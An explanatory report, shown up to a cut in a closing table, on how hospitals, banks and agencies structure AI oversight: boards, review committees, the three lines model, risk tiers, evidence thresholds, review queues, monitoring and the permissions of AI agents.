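# How Organisations Oversee Their Use of AI, and Who Sits on the Oversight Bodies

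## The bodies that oversee AI use and the authority each holds

An organisation that uses artificial intelligence (AI) in its own work, such as a company, hospital or public agency, is a deployer, whether it built the AI system or bought it. It has to decide which uses to allow, on what terms, and who is accountable when one goes wrong. Large deployers commonly divide these decisions among a board of directors, one or more committees and a named senior manager. An oversight body is any standing group that reviews, advises on or decides an organisation's uses of AI. These bodies have names such as AI council, AI governance committee and responsible AI board, but the name doesn't reliably indicate how much authority a body has. Some grew out of older committees for medical ethics or data, and some organisations still assign AI to their existing committees.

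*AI Governance Is No Longer Optional*, by Batchelder and Dale, describes how North Country Hospital, a small rural hospital in Newport, Vermont, handled patient consent when it was considering an ambient scribe in early 2025. An ambient scribe is software that records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the medical note. Physicians asked whether patients had to consent. The hospital already sought consent for human scribes, but it was unclear whether that consent covered recordings on a vendor's servers. The hospital's ethics committee recommended that staff inform patients and obtain their spoken or written consent. It also recommended a dedicated group to set AI policy, because other tools were coming. The hospital then formed an AI committee of clinicians, IT and informatics staff, operations managers, compliance staff and medical ethicists. This committee decided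 what level of consent was required and made sure that patients had an opt-out or an alternative where they needed one.

Managers chose to consider a scribe, the ethics committee gave an opinion, and the AI committee set the terms. Each tool has a "business owner", a manager who must report its results to the AI committee, and the trustees oversee the whole arrangement through the hospital's ordinary reporting channels. It is less clear who gives final approval. Batchelder and Dale write that the committee can "recommend approval", but later refer to the committee's own approval. If it only recommends, they do not name who decides. The American Hospital Association (AHA) published their account in July 2026 as sponsored content. Batchelder's consulting firm was the sponsor and Dale co-chairs the committee, so this is an insiders' description, not an independent test of the arrangement.

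Authority was more clearly divided at the hospital in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*. The ethics committee classified a language-model tool as a practice study, which let staff use it live without a formal trial protocol, and the medical directors jointly authorised it.

### Who decides and who advises

The board of directors (in many hospitals, the trustees) is the highest oversight body. It sets the organisation's strategy and risk appetite, meaning how much and what kinds of risk the organisation will accept in pursuit of its aims. The Human Technology Institute, a research group at the University of Technology Sydney, asks boards to decide how AI can serve the organisation's objectives and how much risk they are willing to accept in the process. Boards have little reason to choose individual tools. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *The Board's Role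 In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026), advises them to concentrate on commercially significant and higher-risk uses and to keep AI as a recurring agenda item.

An executive steering committee consists of senior managers who turn the board's wishes into policies and budgets. Gatimu's *Creating an AI Council*, a Microsoft guide for its customers, assigns this committee to define policy, approve the budget and endorse recommendations, and assigns reviews to a separate core team. Northwell, a New York health system, divides the work similarly, according to This Week Health's *Less Magic, More Augmentation*. Its executive committee keeps the heads of operations, finance and human resources involved in strategy, while leaders from legal, compliance, cybersecurity and risk sit on a security and ethics group.

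A review board examines individual systems or uses, before and after they go live. Some boards can reject or halt a use. CommonSpirit Health, which runs 150 hospitals, has a 25-member committee with people from technology, clinical care, ethics, mission and finance, and AHA's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) reports that it has rejected 17 proposed uses. CommonSpirit tracks 260 active AI tools, but the two numbers do not give a rejection rate, since many of those tools may never have come before the committee as new proposals. TechTarget's *Does your organization need an AI ethics committee?* describes the AI governance committee at BlackLine, an accounting software maker, which makes the final decision on ethical and risk questions and can delay, modify or halt a deployment.

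An advisory board gives opinions but cannot stop a project. Zahra Timsah, who heads a company that sells AI governance software, told TechTarget that a committee unable to influence or stop deployment is "ethics theater". Her criticism does not apply to bodies that have influence but no veto, such as North Country's ethics committee, whose recommendations led the hospital to create its AI committee. *Designing AI Governance Structures* (Spink and Davis, 2025) describes both kinds of body at the drugmaker AstraZeneca. An AI Resolution Board reviews and approves high-risk uses, while a Responsible AI Consultancy Service offers teams guidance without triggering a formal review. The advisory service is useful because a team may ask an adviser about a doubt that it might hesitate to raise with people who can refuse its project.

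Two individuals also have oversight roles. The accountable executive is the one senior manager who answers for AI use across the organisation. Some organisations appoint a chief AI officer, and others give the job to the chief risk officer or the chief operating officer. The project owner (North Country's "business owner") answers for a single tool. For a scribe, this might be the manager of the clinics that use it, who proposes using it, makes sure staff are trained and reports on performance.

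A committee's written charter should state which of these powers it has. If the charter is vague, the quickest way to find out is to check what happened the last time the committee refused a project. If the project owner was free to carry on, the committee is advisory, even if its title suggests more authority.

### One decision down the chain, one problem back up

If every part of this structure worked, a large hospital group might handle an AI scribe as follows. The board accepts the risk of recording patients, on condition that the recordings are used only for patient care. The steering committee turns that into a policy that vendors may use recordings only to produce the note and that patients may refuse to be recorded. The review board checks a particular product against the policy and approves it, approves it with conditions, or rejects it. The project owner then puts an approved product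 into use under any conditions set. Each level sets limits within which the next can act without asking again. In its guidance for banks, IBM calls these limits delegations of authority and treats them, together with the routes for escalating problems to the board, as the key to effective oversight.

CommonSpirit's scribe contract is an example of the approval stage. During renegotiation, the vendor could not meet the group's requirements on the use of patient data, so the 25-member committee dropped it. Daniel Barchi, the group's chief information officer, describes the decision as quick. Having such requirements before negotiations start helps because the committee then only has to check whether the vendor meets them.

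Staff have to report problems up the chain. Rob Allen, chief executive of Intermountain Health, a system of 33 hospitals based in Salt Lake City, told an AHA meeting about an error by a tool that summarises clinical records. A nurse had noted that housekeeping had turned over a room, and the tool wrote that the care team had "cleaned the patient". A similar mistake about a drug or an allergy could injure somebody. When the chain works, the nurse reports the error to the project owner, who finds out whether it is a single slip or part of a pattern and informs the review board, which can restrict or suspend the tool. The accountable executive takes the matter to the board of directors if the errors exceed the risk the directors agreed to, or if the hospital depends on the tool for something critical.

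Oversight depends heavily on people knowing when to pass a problem on. Spink and Davis want explicit, verifiable triggers for doing so, such as the potential for serious harm to customers, the use of sensitive data and the automation of significant decisions. Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), expects boards and senior managers to establish clear internal processes for reporting AI incidents. It also expects an inventory of AI uses that names the people accountable for them, as The Straits Times reported in *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*.

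Boards sit at the top of the oversight chain but can lack the expertise to oversee AI well. Australia's prudential regulator, APRA (2026), examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees in late 2025 and found that many boards still lacked the technical knowledge to challenge management on AI and relied too heavily on presentations and summaries from vendors. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) of about 600 directors of US public companies, 71 per cent said their board needed stronger AI skills. Directors who know a tool mainly through its vendor are poorly placed to notice what the reports they receive leave out.

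### The three lines of defence

To check that people in a chain of authority do what they report, organisations usually use an approach from financial services called the "three lines of defence". The first line is the people who run a system and are responsible for its risks. The second is specialist staff, such as risk managers and compliance officers, who check and challenge the first. The third is internal auditors, who examine whether the first two lines work. According to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a history from a vendor of risk software, many British financial firms had adopted the approach by 2003, and the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, spread it more widely from 2013.

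The IIA dropped the word "defence" from the model's name in 2020. The current version, dated 8 July 2026, is in the IIA's *Statements of Position* and keeps the same core structure. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, stresses the separate standing of internal audit, which reports to the board and may give advice as long as it takes on no management responsibility or decision-making power.

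For the hospital scribe, the project owner and the clinicians would correct faulty notes and look for patterns in the errors. Privacy and risk staff would test the tool and question the owner's figures. An internal auditor would later check whether the tests took place, whether anyone acted on the results, and whether the board received accurate information.

A review board fits this scheme awkwardly because many of its members come from checking functions such as legal, compliance and security, yet approving a use is a management decision. In Protecht's summary, the first line makes decisions, the second improves their quality, and the third gives assurance about the decision process. On that reading, a review board with the power to approve belongs to management, and somebody outside it must check its work. An internal auditor can attend and advise but should have no vote, because the auditor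 may later have to judge the same approval. Spink and Davis raise a related point about IT departments, which often lead the adoption of AI. A department that both installs and oversees a system has a conflict of interest, and a team that delivers a system should never be its only approver.

It is harder to say how much the model achieves for AI. Jonas Schuett argues in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* that it could help AI companies find and close gaps in their coverage of risk, which is a reason to try it but not a measurement of its effect. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, a commentary on the 2026 revision, thinks the new wording is an improvement but doubts that it would change any particular board decision. A more practical problem is that many of the risk and internal audit functions APRA looked at lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI,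 so their checks often lagged behind deployment. In such organisations, perhaps only one of the three lines works for AI.

### Central, federated and mixed arrangements

A deployer must also choose where in its structure to place the power to approve AI uses. In a central arrangement, one body decides for the whole organisation. In a federated arrangement, each business unit or department decides for itself under general policies. In a mixed arrangement, a central body sets policy and approves high-risk uses, and the units decide the rest. The mixed arrangement relies on risk tiers, which group proposed uses by possible harm and determine how much review each use receives. The comparison below follows Spink and Davis, who draw on work with Australian organisations.

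| Arrangement | Speed | Consistency | Local knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Slows as proposals pile up at one body | High, with one standard for all | Weak; the body may miss a unit's particular needs and risks |
| Federated | Fast | Uneven; standards can drift apart | Strong; those who decide know the data and the users |
| Mixed | Fast for low-risk uses, slower for high-risk ones | High, if all units apply the same tiers | Strong for uses the units approve themselves |

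Meeting schedules alone can slow centralised oversight. TechTarget describes an organisation whose main AI governance committee meets quarterly, with extra meetings as needed, while the committees beneath it meet as often as once a week. If every proposal had to go to the main committee, a team that had just missed a meeting could wait three months for a decision on a minor tool. Jefferson, another health system in This Week Health's account, started with an AI steering committee and an imaging committee, and now has 10 subcommittees. This structure brings in specialist knowledge but requires some extra coordination.

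Intermountain's oversight is more federated. Allen wrote responsibility for AI into the charter of every existing board committee rather than creating an AI committee. Cross-functional groups called PULSE teams evaluate, approve and carry out AI projects within their own domains. Their target is to get from idea to decision in 30 days.

In *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science*, a small study of medical research, 22 of 36 US institutions reported making decisions on generative AI centrally. Regulators have sometimes favoured central control too. Spink and Davis cite a 2024 review by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) of 624 AI uses at 23 financial firms. The more mature firms had central arrangements and clear ownership, including an AI committee or council, while the less mature ones tended to be decentralised. But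 ASIC treated clear ownership as part of what made a firm mature, so the finding cannot show that committees produced the maturity, or that customers fared better.

The draft guidelines that Singapore's financial regulator issued in November 2025 proposed dedicated cross-functional oversight for financial institutions with material AI risk, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* reports that the final guidelines, published on 7 October 2026, let institutions use their existing structures if these provide adequate oversight and coordination. Institutions need not set up an AI committee merely to meet the guidelines.

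Spink and Davis still advise most organisations, especially those investing heavily in AI, to start with a dedicated body and central authority, then move the work into ordinary management as they gain experience. The Australian Tax Office instead started with its existing risk and strategy committees, and later added a dedicated data and analytics committee because it needed stronger oversight. Either order can work. There is a good case for having a single body approve high-risk uses, since two departments of the same bank should not apply different standards to the same kind of lending decision, but the case is much weaker for a tool that tidies up meeting notes.

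### One executive or a committee

A deployer with few staff may not need a committee, since one executive can decide quickly and is clearly responsible for the decision. Spink and Davis recommend that organisations with limited resources appoint one accountable executive, who works from templates with the help of a small working group or outside advisers. In a small firm, the chief executive may take this role. A committee of 25 can blur responsibility, because each member may assume that someone else has read the difficult material.

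Brett Oliver, chief medical information officer of Baptist Health Medical Group in Kentucky, also worries about putting a single executive in charge of AI. In *Do health care organizations need a chief AI officer?* (Robeznieks, 2024), he says colleagues will assume that the chief AI officer is handling oversight. He gives the example of a vendor who offers the users of a radiotherapy machine an effortless AI upgrade. Oliver wants those users to ask whether the organisation has evaluated the upgrade, and he thinks they are less likely to ask if one person is responsible for AI. His group set up an oversight committee from its clinical, operational, legal, finance and marketing divisions, with a centre beneath it that does the daily work.

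When one executive decides alone, the most obvious loss is a range of perspectives. Batchelder and Dale found that committee members with little experience of AI asked useful basic questions, such as how a tool would work in a real clinic, while enthusiasts on the committee knew what the tool could do. The organisation may also lose the reasons for past refusals and conditions when that executive leaves, whereas a committee normally changes a few members at a time.

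An executive whose targets include wider use of AI has a conflict of interest when deciding whether to approve it. Without a committee, everyone involved in the decision may have the same conflict. A committee only partly solves this, because members who all report to the same executive will find it hard to refuse a project that executive favours.

Organisations usually combine a responsible executive with a committee. Spink and Davis want a senior executive to be ultimately responsible even where a central committee makes the decisions. Brandon Sammut of Zapier, a software company that decided against a separate ethics committee, told TechTarget that governance without an executive sponsor "becomes advisory at best". High-risk uses should probably have both by default, with one named person who answers for the result and a group that can refuse approval. This recommendation is based on practitioners'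 experience and on argument, not on a comparison of the two arrangements' results.

### How common these bodies are

The counts depend heavily on whom the surveyors asked. Three-quarters of US health systems reported using at least one AI application by 2026, up from 59 per cent a year earlier, according to *Clinical Domain*, a chapter in an online guide for academic hospitals. Another chapter, *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*, cites a 2025 survey by the hospital IT executives' association CHIME and the risk-management firm Censinet, in which 84 per cent of US health systems had some form of AI steering committee. It is odd that more systems had a committee than an AI application, but the figures come from different surveys, and some hospitals may have formed the committee first.

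Across industries the share is lower. In the three surveys that Spink and Davis collect, it ranges from 33 to 55 per cent. Gartner, a research firm, found in 2024 that 55 per cent of 1,808 respondents worldwide had an AI board. The privacy professionals' association IAPP found in 2025 that 39 per cent of 670 respondents had an AI governance committee. In the third survey, 33 per cent of 418 Australian organisations had one in 2025. Among the 50 Australian organisations that scored best on responsible AI, the figure was 90 per cent. Small businesses, which make up 98 per cent of Australian firms, mostly lack the means for a committee, so the share across the whole economy is likely to be well below a third. The number of S&P 500 companies with a designated committee for AI oversight more than tripled in 2025, according to an Ernst & Young analysis that TechTarget cites.

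An organisation with an oversight committee may still lack the policies and inventories the committee works with. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), whose respondents worked in fields such as IT audit, security and privacy, reported that 38 per cent of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28 per cent in 2025. In the CHIME and Censinet survey, only 10 per cent of health systems kept an automated inventory of the AI tools running in their clinics.

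## How a proposed use of AI is reviewed, approved and monitored

A proposed use of AI usually goes through similar stages wherever an organisation places the authority to approve it. Someone requests it, staff enter it in an inventory and give it a risk tier, and reviewers examine evidence in proportion to that tier. The review board then approves the use, approves it with conditions or refuses it. Once the tool is live, somebody has to monitor it, review it again when it changes, and withdraw it if it stops being safe or useful.

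Plans for reviewing, approving and monitoring uses of AI are easy to find. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a systematic review of publications up to March 2026, identified 19 frameworks for health systems alone, and argues that most frameworks miss how governance works in practice. Accounts of a process in operation are rarer. Two of the most detailed come from American hospital groups, and both were written by the people who built the process.

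### Request, inventory and risk tier

*A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* (Wells, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at a large health system in the south-eastern and midwestern United States. The project owner, who must be a clinical leader if the tool is clinical, first fills in a form setting out the problem, the intended use, the expected benefits and the risks, including the worst case. The owner also supplies evidence on the tool's development and performance, and any approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The intended use matters most, because reviewers judge everything else against it. For example, software that summarises a record for a doctor who will also read the record poses less risk than the same software writing directly to the patient.

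Many requests arrive with too little evidence. Wells and colleagues want the staff who screen them to have the power to reject incomplete ones, so that they don't spend their time hunting for documents. Informal screening creates other problems. At Fontys ICT, the computing school of a Dutch university of applied sciences, users had to justify access to the most capable AI models. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025) reports that this requirement made people think about what they needed, but that reviewers applied inconsistent thresholds and left little record of their reasons. Some students asked for models they could already use.

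The organisation then adds the request to the inventory, which should show what each tool may do, what data it can reach and who is responsible for it. Inventories tend to miss AI that nobody formally requested. A vendor may add AI functions to a product that the organisation bought years ago, and staff may use tools without telling anyone. Exclusions also create gaps. Wells and colleagues exclude physical medical devices that contain AI from their review because the FDA already regulates them. The AI upgrade to a radiotherapy machine that worried Brett Oliver in Kentucky could therefore go unreviewed under their process.

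To set the risk tier, a data scientist answers ten screening questions on topics such as more than minor harm, patients' trust, discrimination, sensitive data, and whether users can understand how the tool reached its output. A tool is low risk only if it passes all ten. Any other tool gets an in-depth review, in which a single high-risk answer puts it in the high tier. Wells and colleagues chose this over a weighted score because a total can hide one serious risk among several mild answers. Missing evidence also counts as high risk, so a tool can be placed in the high tier because its risks are unknown. Under a literal reading of the in-depth questions, any tool that records people is high risk, so every ambient scribe would go to the committee.

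This health system rated about half of the tools it reviewed as low risk. Wells and colleagues do not report how many of those later caused problems, which would show whether the screening works. The data scientist settles the answers in discussion with the project owner, who wants the tool, and this can lower a tool's rating to low risk. A second person could check a random sample of low-risk decisions with little extra work.

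On 4 November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework that gives bank examiners a comparable scheme. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) summarises the scheme's four illustrative tiers. Tier 4 covers uses under human control that expose no customer or financial data, and Tier 1 covers uses in which a system with significant autonomy could affect customers or money.

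Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists what examiners may consider in judging a system's tier, including whether someone can reverse its actions, what it has permission to do and how sensitive its data are. Technical sophistication does not decide the tier. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

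### Evidence in proportion to reach

Reviewers next need evidence that the tool works for this use, in this organisation. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* compares frameworks that repeatedly recommend, among other things, studying current practice first, setting specific objectives for the tool, and checking that its training data are representative. The usual statistical tests are hard to apply to generative AI, and Wells and colleagues say they are often impossible, which leaves expert review of outputs and feedback from users.

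Duke University's health system ties the amount of evidence to the number of people who will rely on a use. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, describe its rules for Scout, a language-model tool that answers questions about one patient's record and cites the source of each claim. Users can save an instruction, such as one for summarising an admission, and share it. The requirements grow with the audience:

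| Users | Evidence required | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None beyond Scout's own approval; the user checks every output | The user |
| About 1 to 5 | More than 85 per cent success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, across at least 5 patient cases | Local team |
| About 6 to 20 | At least 30 evaluated runs, with safety added to the criteria, and teaching material | Local team, with central review |
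| All eligible users | Continuing automated fact-checks and audits, with major findings reported | Health-system governance |

This puts effort where a mistake would spread furthest, but the lower thresholds are statistically weak. With five cases, a task must succeed in all five to exceed 85 per cent. If each case either passes or fails, a task with a 20 per cent failure rate will still pass all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

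By early August 2026, users had saved 752 tasks, two of which had completed approval for use across the whole health system. Saved tasks made up only 19 per cent of Scout's use. The rest involved instructions that users wrote or reused themselves, which the staged rules did not cover. A board that approves a general-purpose tool is in effect approving thousands of uses it has not seen, and has to rely on users to check the results.

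Scout went through several reviews. A randomised trial from September to December 2025 found that it cut the time to complete a task by 37.6 per cent, with accuracy no worse by the trial's criteria. From January to April 2026 the information security office tested whether patient data could leak and whether users could misuse the model. Testers failed to extract data across patients, but they found four problems, including audit logs that nobody could verify independently. Scout received security approval on 3 April, and by 27 April it also had confirmation from the compliance office and the committee that oversees clinical algorithms. It launched system-wide on 9 July.

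The security office's review did not cover clinical accuracy, which clinicians checked separately. In April they found that a discharge-summary task sometimes misread dose descriptions and added doses up wrongly. The results looked plausible, so only people who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the error. The developers changed the task to copy medication details word for word and banned dose calculations, then extended the rule to all of Scout. No faulty summary entered a patient's chart. An organisation that had treated the security approval as approval of the whole tool would probably have missed the error.

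### Review and decision

Once the evidence is assembled, high-risk cases go to a board. At Wells and colleagues' health system, the AI governance committee can let a tool proceed under high-risk conditions, send it to a pilot or research study, or stop it. The pilot option is useful because many tools come with too little evidence to approve or reject them confidently.

Some projects change before any board sees them. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials, each from a different federal, state or municipal agency. Specialists in data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility could veto projects at these agencies, and interviewees often described relations with them as adversarial. Some admitted to "self-censorship", cutting a project's scope before involving the reviewers. A count of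 refusals would therefore understate the reviewers' influence. The study cannot show how common this is, because it covered only six people, recruited through a course that one of the researchers coordinated.

The first detailed account of AI review boards in practice is *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024). Its researchers contacted 35 practitioners and interviewed 17 between July and September 2023. Eight worked in industry and three each in academia, government and non-profits. The researchers chose people who did technical or hands-on work over leaders, who might know the policy without having used it. Eight interviewees worked at organisations with a review board, including all four in health and both from finance companies. Five of the eight said their board could stop a project.

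| Board | Members | How they join | Meetings | Decision power | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Privacy officers, researchers, industry and non-profit representatives | Volunteer | Quarterly | None | Not specified |
| Technology | At least one person with a technical and one with a sociotechnical background | Volunteer | As releases require | None | Undecided |
| Health A | One-third from leadership, such as a lead data scientist or director | Volunteer | As releases require | Majority vote | Approvals; problems caught before deployment |
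| Health B | Experts in ethics, privacy, security, law, operations and clinical care | Volunteer | Monthly | Unanimous vote | Undecided |
| Health C | At least a regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operational leader | Part of the job | Monthly, with extra reviews between meetings | Co-chairs decide | Tools registered; reviews and their outcomes |
| Health D | Clinicians | Volunteer | Members review separately | None | Not specified |
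| Finance A | Model risk officers, with data scientists as needed | Part of the job | Members review separately | Consensus | Overdue findings |
| Finance B | Model risk officers, with data scientists as needed | Part of the job | Members review separately | Consensus | No public failures |

Both finance boards and two of the health boards reviewed every model. The others mostly examined documentation or looked at a project when its developers asked. Boards with 12 or more members delegated reviews to groups of three or four. Two boards had more volunteers than they needed, but another struggled to get timely work from volunteers whose main jobs came first. The five boards that could stop a project used four different decision rules, and the rule affects which projects go ahead.

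Approval times varied widely. An interviewee in finance said low-risk approvals could be almost instant, while complex ones took two weeks to a month. An interviewee in health said full approval for a tool used alongside electronic health records could take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. Scout's security and committee review in 2026 took only four months, but one tool at one hospital group does not establish a trend.

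No interviewee could give a clear threshold for a successful board. The measures they used are easy to misread. A rise in problems caught may mean that reviewers have improved or that proposals have got worse, and a board can go years without a public failure by luck. Overdue findings are more informative because they show whether teams fix what reviewers tell them to fix. None of the measures would show that a board had wrongly rejected a useful tool.

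Hadley and colleagues did not seek a representative sample, and their findings describe the summer of 2023, before the EU's AI Act and most organisations' having much experience with generative AI. They also did not record employers' names, so two interviewees could have described the same board. The study is good evidence of how differently boards worked at that time, but not of which design worked best.

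### When requests outrun the board

A board that receives nearly as many requests as it can handle will delay all of them, including those it would approve without hesitation. The simplest formula in queueing theory shows how quickly this happens:

average time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity and arrivals are both in cases per month, and the time includes both waiting and review. Suppose a board can handle 12 cases a month. With 10 arrivals, the average case takes 1/(12 − 10), or half a month. With 11.5 arrivals, it takes 1/(12 − 11.5), or two months, so a 15 per cent rise in requests quadruples the average time. The average number of open cases, which is arrivals multiplied by time, rises from 5 to 23. At 12 arrivals or more, the backlog keeps growing and the averages never stabilise.

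Now suppose that 60 per cent of the 11.5 monthly cases are low risk and go to a fast route. That leaves 4.6 a month for the board, and the average time falls to 1/(12 − 4.6) months, or about four days. Wells and colleagues found that half of cases were low risk, and diverting that share would give an average of about five days.

The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and independently of each other, at a steady average rate, and that one team handles them one at a time, in order. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones, that nobody withdraws a request, and that the process has run long enough to settle. Real boards break most of these assumptions. If a board decides only at monthly meetings, a request that arrives at a random moment waits about two weeks for the next meeting, however short the queue. Four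 days is possible only if members can decide between meetings, as several of the boards in Hadley and colleagues' study did.

The example also overstates the benefit of the fast route, because it assumes the remaining cases are no harder than those moved to it. If a low-risk case took a quarter as long as a complex one, the board can handle only 6.6 complex cases a month, and the average time is 1/(6.6 − 4.6), or half a month, which is still only a quarter of the original delay. This reduction requires the fast route to have its own staff or take almost none of the board's time.

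Some organisations speed up review by approving categories of use. DataIQ's *AI governance in banking* describes standard pathways for common applications, with detailed assessment reserved for those that involve customer decisions, sensitive data or regulatory obligations. The risk is that a harmful use gets approved because somebody put it in the wrong category. Slow review also creates a safety risk, since staff who expect to wait two months may not ask for approval at all.

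### Monitoring, renewed review and withdrawal

Approval is based on evidence about a particular tool and a particular use, and both can change afterwards. Wells and colleagues require each project owner to confirm at regular intervals that the tool still serves the approved use and delivers the expected benefit, and that the data and workflow have not changed substantially. The owner must also confirm that no unforeseen risks or new regulatory concerns have appeared. This takes little effort and keeps one person responsible. However, the owner usually has the most to lose from reporting that the tool has fallen short, so somebody else should check the answers against usage data and error reports.

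Periodic confirmation cannot catch a mistake in today's patient note. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of human oversight. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or stops individual outputs, as when a radiologist fixes an AI-written report. In systemic oversight, people look for patterns across many cases and change the system or the work around it. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. For an ambient scribe, systemic oversight depends on someone collecting clinicians' corrections. Seven of the 17 people Hadley and colleagues interviewed named continuing monitoring as a challenge.

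Organisations can review a use of AI again on a fixed schedule or after a trigger, such as an incident, a new kind of data or a changed model. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* reports that banks are moving lower-tier models from periodic checks to trigger-based ones, which frees reviewers for riskier models. But a trigger works only if somebody notices it, and a vendor can change the model in a product without the customer knowing. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* advises banks to consider contract terms that cover material changes to AI functions.

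An organisation can also approve some changes in advance. US rules on medical devices let a manufacturer specify certain future modifications, and how it will develop and validate them, in what *From scanner to scalpel* calls a predetermined change control plan. A review board could similarly let a team update an AI scribe's model if the new version passes the same tests as the old one, but require a fresh review before the scribe starts to suggest diagnoses.

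When the board approves a tool, it should also set the conditions for withdrawing it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends a rollback plan before a high-risk tool goes live. Joseph (2025), in *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI*, describes an automatic version in which software compares the tool's performance with a baseline every day or week, alerts the clinical owner when a measure passes its threshold, and triggers a safeguard such as a rollback if the measure concerns safety. Joseph presents a design with two pilots and does not test whether such rollbacks prevent harm. When a tool is turned off, staff need another way to do the task, which becomes harder the longer they have relied on the tool, and someone must find and correct the records it has already affected. Duke logs every run of a saved task partly so that it can identify the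 users whom a defect may have affected.

It is uncertain how many organisations could withdraw an AI tool quickly. For its *US Banking AI Risk and Governance Index*, Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products, asked 230 banking professionals to pick the area in which their bank was least prepared. Of these, 34 per cent chose kill switches and 38 per cent chose reporting AI failures to regulators. Together they make up the 72 per cent in American Banker's headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. The survey does not show how many banks lack a kill switch, because a bank can be least prepared in an area and still have something in place.

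### AI agents that change and act between reviews

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, often by using other software. It may hold login credentials, change records or make payments. One-off approval suits a tool that does the same thing every time and waits for a person to use the result. It suits an agent less well, because an agent can do something its reviewers never tested and may finish before anyone checks. Its behaviour may also change when someone edits its instructions, a vendor updates the model, or it gains access to another system.

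In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The new version, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), left out generative and agentic AI because these were "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* pointed out that banks still had to choose suitable controls for such systems themselves. The OCC went further in its November framework. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the framework warns that validation at a single point in time may not be enough when outputs vary or when models, prompts or third-party components change.

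Schmitz and colleagues' study of German agencies shows why existing procedures work poorly for AI agents. Project teams consulted the specialist reviewers in response to events such as a new project, type of data or feature. The interviewees did not generally regard oversight as continuing after approval. AI agents produce many more such events, and they cross departmental boundaries, so it is less clear which department should report them.

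The board that can handle 12 cases a month has only 4.6 full reviews a month after creating its fast route. If eight agents are added, each with one material change a month that needs a fresh review of ordinary length, the board will have 12.6 cases a month. That is more than its capacity, so its backlog will grow for as long as this continues. The board can hire more reviewers or let some changes through unreviewed, but with dozens of agents it will probably have to move some of the checking elsewhere.

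Schmitz and colleagues propose moving much of the oversight of AI agents to the departments whose work the agents do, with central coordination. Those departments can recognise a correct result, but they are busy, and interviewees described digital skills outside specialist units as generally low. Staff who work with an agent every day may also come to trust it too much. The researchers therefore expect some central oversight to remain necessary.

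A board can also approve what an agent has permission to do, such as the systems it may enter, the largest payment it may make and the actions that need a person's consent. These limits can hold even when the model changes, provided that software outside the agent enforces them. According to the Reuters report *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026), US regulators were asking banks in October 2026 what limits they place on agents, how they approve and monitor agents' actions, whether they can audit the decisions, and how they would shut an agent down.

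Consent is a weak safeguard if the person giving it cannot judge the action. Gaube and colleagues argue that overseers need both the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to intervene, and that without them an organisation has only an illusion of human control. An employee who must approve hundreds of agent actions an hour has the power to intervene but hardly any time to understand each action. Organisations would do better to ask for consent less often, and only for actions that are hard to reverse.

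Duke limited Scout to tasks that each concern one patient. Scout searches in several steps, as an agent does, but it keeps no memory between tasks and does not recommend treatment. In May 2026, after the security office and the oversight committee had cleared Scout, its developers still found a rare fault. If a component that retrieves evidence failed partway through a task, Scout could in principle give an answer with no evidence behind it, because the check for evidence ran only once, too early to catch the failure. The developers moved the check to just before every answer and added two tests that run before each new version goes live. A one-off review could easily have missed this fault, because it depended on a failure at a particular moment.

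## Which professional functions hold seats

Oversight bodies usually fill their seats by professional function, such as security, law or finance, because no single profession can answer every question an AI use raises. At Duke, for example, clinicians caught dosing errors that the security office's review of Scout did not cover. Members also bring the habits of their professions, so when most of them come from one function, they tend to miss the same things.

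### What each function contributes

The questions below are ones that a hospital might ask about an ambient scribe.

| Function | Question it is best placed to answer | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Will the scribe work with our existing systems, and who will maintain it? | Favours tools it has already chosen or built |
| Data science | Do the vendor's test results hold for our patients and accents? | Favours what it can measure |
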